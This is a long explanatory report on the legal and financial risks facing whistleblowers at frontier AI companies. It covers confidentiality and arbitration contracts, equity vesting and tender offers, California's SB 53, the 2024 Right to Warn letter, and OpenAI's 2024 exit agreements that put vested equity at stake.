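# Legal and financial risk to whistleblowers at frontier AI companies

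## Whistleblowing, leaking and the contracts that AI company staff sign

Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Whistleblowers are usually employees, who tend to see problems first and who risk losing their salary by reporting them. Whistleblowing is harder at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, for two reasons. Much of what worries staff may break no law, and a large part of their pay comes as shares, which for most of these companies' history they could sell only when the employer arranged a sale.

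The word "insider" covers current and former employees, contractors and outside testers, all of whom hold non-public knowledge of AI companies.

### What insiders can see

A frontier AI company develops frontier models, the most capable of the general-purpose systems that write text, produce computer code and analyse data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and from the Chinese firms Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, as frontier models. SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that use at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. It places stricter duties on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a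 guide for laboratory staff.

The public learns about these systems mostly from what the developers choose to publish. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues drew on, scored 14 developers on how much they disclose. They averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about what they do to reduce those risks. Those scores are two years old, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but each company still writes its own. An employee can see the test logs behind a published safety claim. She may know whether the model's weights (the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run) are protected by working access controls, which outsiders often cannot establish even for leading developers. She may also have attended the meeting where evaluators asked for more time before release and were refused.

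### Four acts that people confuse

A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, whatever its motive and whether or not the law protects it. Some whistleblowers leak, but an engineer who only warns her own manager does not. Leaks also include disclosures that are not whistleblowing, such as selling source code to a competitor.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that trains a model that beats its rivals on many benchmarks. A routine internal test then shows that the model will plan and execute cyberattacks if someone bypasses its safeguards. These attacks could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass, otherwise ignores the danger, and publicly misrepresents the test results. An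 evaluator who knows the real results has several options, and her legal position depends on which she chooses.

She could criticise the company using public facts, perhaps in an article arguing that its published safety policy is too thin for a model this capable. A confidentiality agreement would not cover the article, because it reveals no secrets. A non-disparagement clause would, because it is a promise not to criticise the company, even using public facts. Her freedom to publish therefore depends largely on whether she has signed one. She would also have to leave out the test results, which the public hasn't seen.

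She could report the results to a government agency. Many confidentiality agreements, read literally, forbid sharing confidential facts outside the company. But an agency can investigate, and it can keep the information from competitors. Bommasani and colleagues thought that companies could share sensitive commercial information with government at little risk, provided the government keeps it secure. Lawmakers have generally written whistleblower protections with reports to agencies in mind, along with reports to people inside the company who have the authority to fix the problem.

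The evaluator's position becomes much weaker if she gives the same results to a journalist. Publication would also reveal them to rivals and attackers, and it can permanently destroy the value of a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. As Bullock and Arnold point out, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792), the federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would not protect disclosures to the media or to watchdog groups. This exclusion has a real drawback, because journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to spot a technology's harms. An evaluator who goes to the press will probably also want to stay anonymous. How well she can do so depends on her anonymity set, the group of people who could be the source on the available evidence. If nine people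 saw the results, the set is those nine people.

Finally, she could copy the test logs and take them home, whether or not she also discloses anything. The company's complaint here would concern its property, and it need not show that an outsider ever read the files. elinfonet's template *Confidentiality & Invention-Assignment Agreement* requires departing employees to return all materials containing confidential information, "in any form", and keep no copies. Documents often make a report more credible, but the law may protect what she tells an agency and still leave her open to legal action over how she got them.

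### What staff sign on joining

The first of the usual contracts is the confidentiality agreement, or NDA, in which the employee promises not to reveal the employer's non-public information. Generic American templates show its normal form, though any one company's text may be wider or narrower. Under Wharton's *Sample X NonCompetition Agreement* (2018), the employee must keep all confidential information secret during the job "and at all times thereafter", even if it isn't marked confidential, so an unmarked test result can still be covered. The sample contract provisions of SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, list source code, technical designs and plans for new products among the things to keep secret. In return for signing, the employee gets the job and ordinarily no separate payment.

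Many templates now exempt some reports to government. The elinfonet template preserves the employee's right to report "possible violations of law" to an agency, wording that does not obviously cover a danger that breaks no law. It also requires employees to get the legal department's written consent before any disclosure that they believe may be permitted. A later clause on protected rights overrides this requirement for reports to agencies, but a frightened employee might miss that.

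It is uncertain whether a court would enforce a broad NDA against someone who reported a serious danger. Bullock and Arnold see some chance that a lawsuit to enforce one would fail under existing state law, but add that the threat of a lawsuit could still discourage people from reporting. This is called a chilling effect, meaning silence caused by fear of punishment, whether or not the punishment would be lawful or likely.

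An invention assignment normally comes with the NDA, often in the same document. In another SHRM template, the employee hands over all rights in her inventions, ideas and discoveries "without further compensation", but may still use her general skills and knowledge after she leaves. This routine term has little to do with speech, but it matters when an employee takes documents, because the company probably owns even a test that an evaluator designed herself.

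Forced arbitration sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. OpenAI's *Arbitration Agreement* binds people from when they apply for a job, and it explicitly covers disputes over whistleblowing, retaliation and trade secrets. A single arbitrator decides, with no jury, and employees cannot combine their claims. Before the hearing, each side may take sworn testimony from the other side's experts and up to three witnesses of fact, or more if the arbitrator allows it. The arbitrator also rules on most challenges to the agreement's validity.

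In return for the applicant's agreement to arbitrate, OpenAI submits its own claims to the same process and pays the arbitrator's fees. The agreement restricts where people may sue but leaves them free to report to government agencies, and it excludes certain claims that federal law keeps out of arbitration. As an exception, either side may ask a court for a temporary order to enforce an agreement "designed to prevent irreparable harm". A company trying to stop an imminent disclosure could plausibly go straight to a judge on that ground, while an employee seeking compensation for her dismissal would have to wait out a 30-day cooling-off period and then go to arbitration.

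### Equity, vesting and tender offers

Business Insider noted in 2024 that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, with staff accepting a lower starting salary for the chance of a large gain later. Companies offer equity to many staff besides researchers. A 2024 Anthropic advertisement for an administrative job offered $140,000 to $190,000 and described equity as "a major component" of the total, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*.

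Equity vests in stages, meaning that employees earn it by working for a set period, and they normally lose whatever has not vested when they leave. It may be granted as share units or as options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price). At the end of September 2026, holders of Anthropic's options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. The company's filing does not show how these gains divide among individuals.

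Vested shares can still be hard to sell. Anthropic's shares had "no public market" (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026) until the company listed on the stock market in November 2026. Private companies deal with this through tender offers, in which staff may sell some of their shares on terms the company largely controls. In 2025 Anthropic offered current and former staff with at least two years' service the chance to sell back up to 20% of their shares, with a cap of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

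In a hypothetical example, an engineer receives 48,000 share units, which vest at 1,000 a month over four years, and the latest price is $25. After 30 months she has 30,000 vested units, worth $750,000 on paper, and 18,000 unvested units, worth $450,000. If the company dismisses her that day, she loses the unvested units. She keeps the vested ones but cannot use them to pay a lawyer until she can sell them. The company then holds a tender offer on Anthropic's 2025 terms. She sells 20% of her vested units, which is 6,000, and receives $150,000 before tax. She has to hold the other $600,000 worth until the next offer or a listing. If the company leaves her out of the next offer, she keeps those units but may have nobody to sell them to.

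OpenAI staff and other holders sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic plans employee tender offer at US$350 billion valuation*. Anthropic's tender offer of April 2026 came to about $4.66 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which took the figure from Anthropic's filing.

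After a listing, the company no longer decides whether staff can sell their shares at all, but it keeps some control over sales. According to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, Anthropic's staff may sell 10% of their shares on the first trading day and another 35% after a set of financial results. From then on, most must use trading plans that fix the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many employees must wait 60 days before a plan takes effect. Someone who expects to need money for a legal dispute would have to plan months ahead.

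### What staff sign on leaving

A departing employee remains bound by her original NDA, but she doesn't owe the company any new promises. A company that wants more from her has to offer something in return, normally severance pay. In exchange, she typically gives up her legal claims against the company and confirms her duty of confidentiality, and sometimes she also accepts a non-disparagement clause. If she refuses, she loses only the severance. She can lose more if the company puts at stake something she has already earned, as OpenAI did with vested equity in the exit papers that became public in May 2024.

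### Retaliation, and dangers that break no law

Retaliation means penalizing someone for making a disclosure. Dismissal is the obvious form. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, also lists demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment, as Kodama and Chen set out. The code covers "direct or indirect" detriment, which probably includes exclusion from a share sale, though the list does not mention share sales.

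A disclosure is protected if a statute forbids punishing someone for making it. Whether a disclosure qualifies depends on its content, who receives it and what the discloser believed. The belief normally has to be reasonable, but it need not be correct. If the company punishes the employee anyway, she has a legal claim, but the protection does not entitle her to stay in her job while the claim is pending unless another rule applies.

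Most whistleblower statutes fit the content of AI concerns badly because they developed around reports of lawbreaking, in which the employee can point to a written rule that the conduct broke. The evaluator in Bullock and Arnold's case has no such rule to point to. They thought it highly uncertain whether her company had done anything illegal under the law of mid-2025. They therefore doubted that she would have any remedy if it fired her for a confidential report to the right agency. Bommasani and colleagues raised a similar case, in which a company releases a model in breach of its own safety policy but may not violate any law.

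SB 53 has since narrowed this gap in California. A large developer may now be breaking the law if it violates its own published framework or misleads the public about catastrophic risk. The statute also protects some reports of danger from staff who work on risk, even when no law has been broken. But if the company had published a weak framework, kept to it and said nothing false, the model would be just as dangerous, and a colleague outside the risk team would again have no violation to report.

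Protecting everyone who reports a sincere worry would also cause problems. A report of danger is partly a forecast, and experts disagree about how likely the most serious AI harms are. Bullock and Arnold warn that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees pass technical secrets to competitors with impunity. The federal bill therefore requires a "substantial and specific" danger, a standard that already applies to disclosures by federal employees. Bullock and Arnold expect this to exclude fears of highly speculative future harm. An evaluator with a failed test result could probably meet the standard, but a researcher who thinks the next model, still in training, will be beyond the company's control would find it much harder.

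## Three views of how dangerous it is for insiders to speak

Even people who think insiders should report dangers disagree about how much insiders risk by doing so. Campaigners, whistleblower lawyers and some former employees believe that an insider who speaks up can lose their career and a great deal of money. Other former employees and some legal commentators think the legal danger is smaller than it looks. OpenAI, which has faced the most public disputes of this kind, says it punishes people for mishandling secrets, not for raising concerns.

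### The risk is grave

The best-known statement of this view is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published on 4 June 2024. Seven signed by name. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, formerly of Anthropic, still worked at Google DeepMind. The other six, four current and two former OpenAI employees, signed anonymously. The eminent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

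The signatories believed that AI could bring enormous benefits, but also harms ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction. They argued that companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that specially designed corporate structures would not change this. (OpenAI, for instance, had a nonprofit parent.) The companies knew a great deal about what their systems could do and how adequate their safeguards were, but had only weak duties to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Until governments could oversee the companies effectively, employees were among the few people who could hold them to account.

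But the signatories said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower law focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Some also feared retaliation, given the industry's history. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

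- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
- It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
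- It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the most demanding because it would cover some leaks. The signatories limited it by accepting that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. Until such a process exists, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

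Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that OpenAI replied by agreeing that "rigorous debate is crucial" and set up an anonymous hotline. It also complains that the group offered few details. In the accompanying press coverage, Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories' contracts may explain why they said so little. Either way, the letter is weak evidence about the dangers of AI. It is better evidence of employees' fear of speaking, since all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

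Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders, has since developed the argument with several allies in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025). The paper points out that Congress has passed whistleblower laws for aviation, food safety, nuclear power and mining, but none for AI. OpenAI employees have therefore turned to securities law, arguing that a company that breaks its public safety promises misleads its investors. Staff would have no such claim against a company that made no promises, even if it built something just as dangerous.

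SB 53 has since given some staff in California another route, but whistleblower lawyers doubt it is enough. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg object that the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They add that the law does not expressly let whistleblowers recover compensation for economic harm or emotional distress. They think most AI whistleblowers still face "career retaliation and financial ruin". Two American advocacy groups, the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project, have endorsed the federal bill, which was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech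 Industry Insiders* (2026).

Contracts and money also deter insiders from speaking, on top of the gap in legal protection. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, cite a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The report found that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. Employees may also have equity at stake. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Staff who depend on tender offers to sell their shares have reason to stay on good terms with their employer even after they leave, though less so at Anthropic since its listing. Sayidali and colleagues also worry about unpaid outside testers,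 who have no salary to lose but can lose their access if they find something the company dislikes.

An employer can also usually give another reason for a dismissal. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers alleged that this was a pretext. One of them, Jasmine Wang, said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raises concerns "could be next", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but colleagues who believe the researchers may keep quiet even if OpenAI's account is true. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) argues more generally that fear of legal, financial and reputational consequences can deter insiders even without direct retaliation.

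Staff themselves have given some evidence of such fear. Koch's organisation, then called OAISIS, surveyed AI employees anonymously, and Wilson and colleagues quoted some of the answers. One employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" for using official channels. Another believed that going to the government would have breached a confidentiality agreement. But a few selected answers cannot show how common these beliefs are.

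### The risk is smaller than insiders fear

Few people argue outright that insiders face little risk in speaking, and most who supply evidence for this view also want stronger protection for whistleblowers. The arguments for it are scattered across forum comments, legal commentary and the public record. They are that lawsuits over safety warnings seem rare, that suing a critic would hurt the company, that many people criticise their former employers and do well, and that the law already gives some protection.

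*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong forum post about OpenAI's exit contracts, warns that a former employee who wrote something critical might in principle owe damages far beyond her net worth. The most direct statement of a less alarming view is a comment on that post by someone who had signed one of the contracts and gone on to work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities. After getting legal advice, the commenter thought the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, and could not recall ever making a decision out of concern about financial penalties. The commenter added that suing someone for reasonable safety criticism would be "totally against OpenAI's interests". Hilton, who signed the open letter a few days later, also argued that the post read one of the clauses too broadly.

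A company's need for staff gives it a reason not to retaliate against insiders who speak. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thinks AI companies are afraid that their employees will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he calls the record of public pressure on them "pretty remarkable" given how modest the effort has been. A lawsuit against a sincere safety researcher would probably alarm the people a company wants to recruit. Wiblin does not conclude that speaking is safe, though, and he thought OpenAI's stated reasons for the 2026 firings were weak.

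Many people criticise these companies openly. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, published a resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril". The same week, Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in a New York Times essay attacking its advertising plans, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported. Geoffrey Irving, another former OpenAI employee, wrote critically about the company during its 2023 board crisis, and by 2024 he was research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute.

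The Sharma and Hitzig cases reveal little about what would happen to an evaluator who handed over secret test results. Sharma did not say specifically why he was leaving, and Hitzig objected to a business strategy. The sample is also skewed, because it omits people who decided that speaking was too dangerous.

The legal part of the case rests on the public policy exception. American employers can normally dismiss staff for any reason, but courts in most states make an exception when a dismissal violates public policy. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, told TechTarget in *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws* that about 45 states have such an exception and that whistleblowers can use it without proving a violation of law. He thinks it should cover someone with a valid concern about a catastrophe. Wilson and colleagues read the exception much more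 narrowly, because courts have required the employee to identify a specific statute that the employer violated. Kohn may be right about how judges ought to treat a warning about AI, but an employee who relies on his view would be predicting that judges will agree.

Employers' lawyers also take retaliation claims seriously. Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, warned in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that people dismissed after raising concerns about AI safeguards may sue under California and New York law, even if no federal agency gets involved. The firm has an interest in stressing dangers it helps clients manage, but its advice still gives those clients a reason to hesitate before firing anyone. Debevoise also reported that federal support for whistleblowers has weakened. Awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, fell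 steeply to $60 million in its 2025 financial year. The SEC has also brought fewer cases against companies whose agreements discourage people from contacting it.

AI staff may also be better able to defend themselves than most whistleblowers. In the forum thread *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, one commenter questioned the need for free legal help, since former OpenAI staff "have the resources" to hire lawyers. Another thought that people who had not signed an exit agreement could probably keep both their equity and their freedom to speak if they consulted a lawyer before leaving, which is good advice for those who can afford one.

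The biggest problem for this view is that its best source, the METR commenter, supports only part of it. The commenter thought that many researchers, including the commenter, had felt unable to criticise AI companies honestly outside a small circle. The commenter blamed confidentiality agreements and companies' informal power. Companies could lose interest in joint research, make trouble for a critic's colleagues or lie about the critic's conduct. Some researchers also preferred to be seen as neutral experts. Someone can therefore be right that OpenAI would not sue and still expect to suffer for speaking. Another commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that legal battles carry "huge risk and cost" even for people likely to win.

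Concern for reputation does not always restrain a company. Meta used an arbitration clause to stop a former employee, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her critical book about Facebook, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* The case shows that a large technology company may accept bad publicity to enforce a contract, although her book was not a warning about frontier AI.

### Confidentiality is legitimate, and reports should start inside

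Companies have a strong reason to guard some information, whatever they think of whistleblowers. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and knowledge of how to train it could help a competitor or a hostile state. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines these dangers and proposes that outside reviewers check whether companies follow their own safety policies. It cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a security review and later exploited it to reach sensitive data at the bank Capital One.

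Good intentions do not remove this danger. A reviewer who stores files carelessly gives attackers another place to look, as does an evaluator who keeps test logs on a laptop at home. But Homewood and colleagues were writing about authorised reviewers. They recommended that companies vet reviewers, limit what each one can see and record which files they open, rather than keep outsiders away. They thought that with such precautions, reviews might improve security more than they endanger it. Their evidence therefore supports careful disclosure to a trusted recipient much better than it supports silence.

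Confidentiality may also help people argue frankly at work. An engineer who expects her draft risk assessment to appear in a newspaper may soften it or raise the matter only in conversation. Lawsuits create similar pressure, because records showing that a company knew about a harm and failed to respond can help establish negligence, as Homewood and colleagues note. This is a fair reason to protect unfinished internal discussions, but a poor one for hiding a final test result that contradicts what the company has told the public.

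Executives also worry about losing control of their own organisations. Transformer argues that they are right to fear that staff could release trade secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing". In the 2026 dispute, OpenAI distinguished between raising concerns and breaking its rules on sensitive information. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," an unnamed research leader wrote in a memo that the company gave to NPR, the American public radio network. OpenAI said it agreed with the dismissed researchers' safety recommendations, but that the researchers had broken those rules more than once. The distinction makes sense in principle, but it is hard for outsiders to check when the company does not publish the details.

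Wilson and colleagues think that companies exaggerate the threat to trade secrets. The finding that a model is dangerous may not be a trade secret, even if the method used to train it is. An insider who needs secret material as proof can show it only to the authorities. Wilson and colleagues found few examples of whistleblowers harming a company by exposing its secrets, and in those the secret was part of the wrongdoing. At the blood-testing company Theranos, for instance, staff revealed that the technology did not work. But past cases may be a poor guide to AI, because a leaked file about a dangerous AI capability could help attackers as well as competitors.

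The argument for reporting internally first is mainly practical. Managers can stop a release faster than a regulator can open a case, and they may know facts that the employee does not. Debevoise advises companies to investigate promptly, protect employees who report anonymously and explain the costs and constraints behind a decision, partly because frustrated employees are more likely to take their complaints outside the company. It warns that government rewards can discourage internal reporting. A Justice Department programme that began in 2024 pays only for information that the government does not already have, so an employee has a reason to report to the department before her company does.

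Campaigners for whistleblowers accept much of this. The AI Whistleblower Initiative expects staff to raise most risks internally first (*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*), and Koch told Transformer that good internal systems catch problems early and reduce misconduct. The signatories of the open letter were also willing to start with an anonymous process if it was adequate. The disagreement is about who decides whether a process is adequate and what an employee may do when it fails. Transformer noted that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Another AI company, which Koch would not name, sent his organisation a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their reporting policies.

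### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions:

- What can a company sue a former employee for? The LessWrong post and the METR commenter reached opposite conclusions about the same exit contract. Even if the commenter was right, that settles only the case of criticism based on public facts.
- How often do companies retaliate? Lawsuits are usually visible, but a stalled promotion or a lost research partnership may leave no public trace. Koch wants companies to publish figures on how staff use their internal channels and how each case ends. OpenAI had not committed to this by December 2025.
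- What does the law cover? Kohn and Wilson and colleagues disagree about whether existing state rules protect a warning of catastrophe when the employer has broken no law. It is also unclear whether courts would treat the loss of equity as retaliation.
- Are insiders more afraid than the facts justify? If they wrongly believe that a court would enforce their NDAs, clear information about their rights would help. If they correctly expect to lose research partners or future jobs, they need something else. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview with Koch, reports that over 90% could not name a single organisation that supports whistleblowers, so at least some of the problem seems to be missing information.
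- Do secure channels lower the risk? Koch's organisation runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders seek advice anonymously through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from. But Tor cannot enlarge the anonymity set if few colleagues knew the secret.

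## The OpenAI exit agreements and the use of equity as leverage

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff in their exit papers that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Most people signed. OpenAI says it never carried out the threat.

### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI's exit agreement included a general release, in which departing employees gave up their legal claims against the company, as well as confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. In the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, Kelsey Piper (2024) reported that the agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

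Companies normally pay severance for promises like these. OpenAI instead offered employees the equity they had already earned, according to Piper's second investigation for Vox, which drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. A separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign the release if they wanted to keep their vested units, but in two cases the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them, and OpenAI replied that it required a signature within seven days. When a second asked for two more weeks, OpenAI said that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

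One former employee turned down the first agreement and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers and threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers and any other share sale the company arranged if he didn't sign. He would still own his units, but he might have no way to sell them for years. Even signing did not guarantee a place in those sales. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that the exit papers also required sellers to comply with all company policies, "as determined by OpenAI". Under that wording, OpenAI could exclude someone it accused of mishandling secrets without first proving the accusation to a court or arbitrator.

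These powers came from the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed staff equity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the documents in April 2023. They repeated the 60-day rule. They also allowed OpenAI, at its "sole and absolute discretion", to cut to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed and to decide who could sell in a tender offer.

Another clause let OpenAI force former employees to sell their units for "fair market value". Staff had told the tax authorities at each grant that the fair market value of their units was $0, so they asked OpenAI whether they could now lose everything. The value of units can change in the years after a grant, and OpenAI told CNBC that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

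### The secrecy clause and Kokotajlo's refusal

Signatories could not acknowledge that the agreement existed, so they could not warn colleagues who were about to leave or explain to a journalist why they had nothing to say. As a result, each departing employee first saw the terms when a deadline was already running. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because they had promised not to complain.

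Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision on vested equity dated from 2019, which means it went unreported for about five years. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI*, a commentary on the affair, blames the secrecy clause. He says that Daniel Kokotajlo was the first to refuse to sign, and that everyone who had signed before him was barred from talking about it. Vox reported only that most people signed, so others may have refused earlier and kept quiet.

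Kokotajlo had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than people). He refused to sign and said publicly that refusing had cost him a great deal of money. Later accounts put his equity at nearly $2 million. His original duty to protect OpenAI's secrets still applied, but he had not promised to hide the exit agreement. Only people who refused to sign and accepted the financial loss were free to describe the threat to their equity.

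He made that choice without knowing that OpenAI would back down. Someone with debts or a family to support might reasonably have signed, and no one could tell from her signature whether she had concerns.

### What OpenAI released people from

Piper's first article appeared on 17 May 2024. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told her that this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

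The next day Altman apologised on X, saying he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. Kwon told staff that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. On 22 May Vox published documents that made these accounts harder to believe. Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day condition, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents. The signatures do not prove that either man lied, since executives do sign papers they have not read closely. But the threat was written into the documents that governed staff equity, and OpenAI's representatives were enforcing the deadlines that spring.

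Altman and other executives took questions from staff that day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May OpenAI told its former employees, in a memo obtained by CNBC, that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce their non-disparagement clauses or any non-solicitation clauses, which typically bar recruiting former colleagues. A spokesperson added that OpenAI would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.

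OpenAI did not release former staff from mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a "majority" of former staff. Mutual clauses probably went mainly to senior people with the bargaining power to ask for them. If so, the exception applied to few people, but they included some of those who knew most.

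The announced release did not cover confidentiality obligations. A former evaluator could now say that OpenAI tested its models badly, but she would still breach her NDA if she published the confidential results that proved it. The memo also did not settle who could sell shares. In late May a former employee asked OpenAI whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers "under any circumstances" and, if so, under which ones. OpenAI had not answered him by the time CNBC published its report on 11 June.

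### Control without a lawsuit

A company can keep a former employee out of a tender offer just by leaving her off the list, whereas to sue her it would have to identify the promise she broke, pay lawyers and accept publicity. Once excluded, she must bring a claim herself, perhaps without knowing why the company left her out, and under a contract that gives it sole discretion. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep "a lot of discretion" over how they buy back their equity. Some proposed laws would name the loss of equity as a form of retaliation, but today she would probably first have to persuade a court or arbitrator that it counts as one.

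A company can also gain leverage over former staff by limiting how much equity they can sell and when. OpenAI told CNBC in June 2024 that all eligible current and former staff had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed. But former staff usually sold months later, and in at least two tender offers they could sell only $2 million each, while current staff could sell $10 million. Under those limits and at a constant price, a current employee with $12 million of vested units could sell them all in two offers, while a former employee with the same holding would need six. OpenAI planned to hold about one offer a year.

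Some of these rules had an ordinary business purpose. Former staff who worked for competitors could not join the official tender offers and had to sell directly to OpenAI or to investors it approved. OpenAI said that the law required it to share certain information with everyone in the same offer, and that past offers had disclosed detailed financial data and unfinished negotiations with Microsoft. This is a fair reason to exclude competitors' employees, but it also meant that someone who left for a rival over safety would have worse access to the money in their equity.

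A shareholder excluded from a buyback can end up better off. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's 2025 buyback used the price from its funding round that March. A German market report, *Anthropic Aktie*, gives the early 2025 price as $5.61 a share, adjusted for a later split. Anthropic sold shares at $83 when it listed in November 2026, so someone who missed the buyback and kept her shares then held stock worth nearly fifteen times the buyback price. But she could not have known that in 2025, and she could not have used unsold shares to pay her rent or legal fees in the meantime.

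Using equity as leverage also harms the company. Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps technology workers sell shares in private companies, told CNBC that employees eventually leave and notice how the company treats people who have left. One OpenAI employee who resigned that June told colleagues on the company's internal messaging system that his trust in its leaders was "completely broken".

Later that month OpenAI changed its rules on share sales. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) described the new terms, which the table compares with the earlier ones.

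| OpenAI's power | Earlier terms | Position by late June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling vested units | Possible if the leaver did not sign within 60 days, or if OpenAI dismissed her | OpenAI says it never will |
| Forcing a sale at fair market value | Possible at any time after someone left | OpenAI will not enforce the clause and will revise the documents |
| Limiting how much people sell | $2 million for former staff and $10 million for current staff in at least two offers | Same limit for everyone |
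| Separating staff who joined competitors | No access to official tender offers | Same treatment as other former staff |
| Choosing who sells first | Former staff usually sold months later | Current staff have priority if people want to sell more than investors will buy |
| Limiting donations of shares to charity | Rounds for current staff only | Not addressed |

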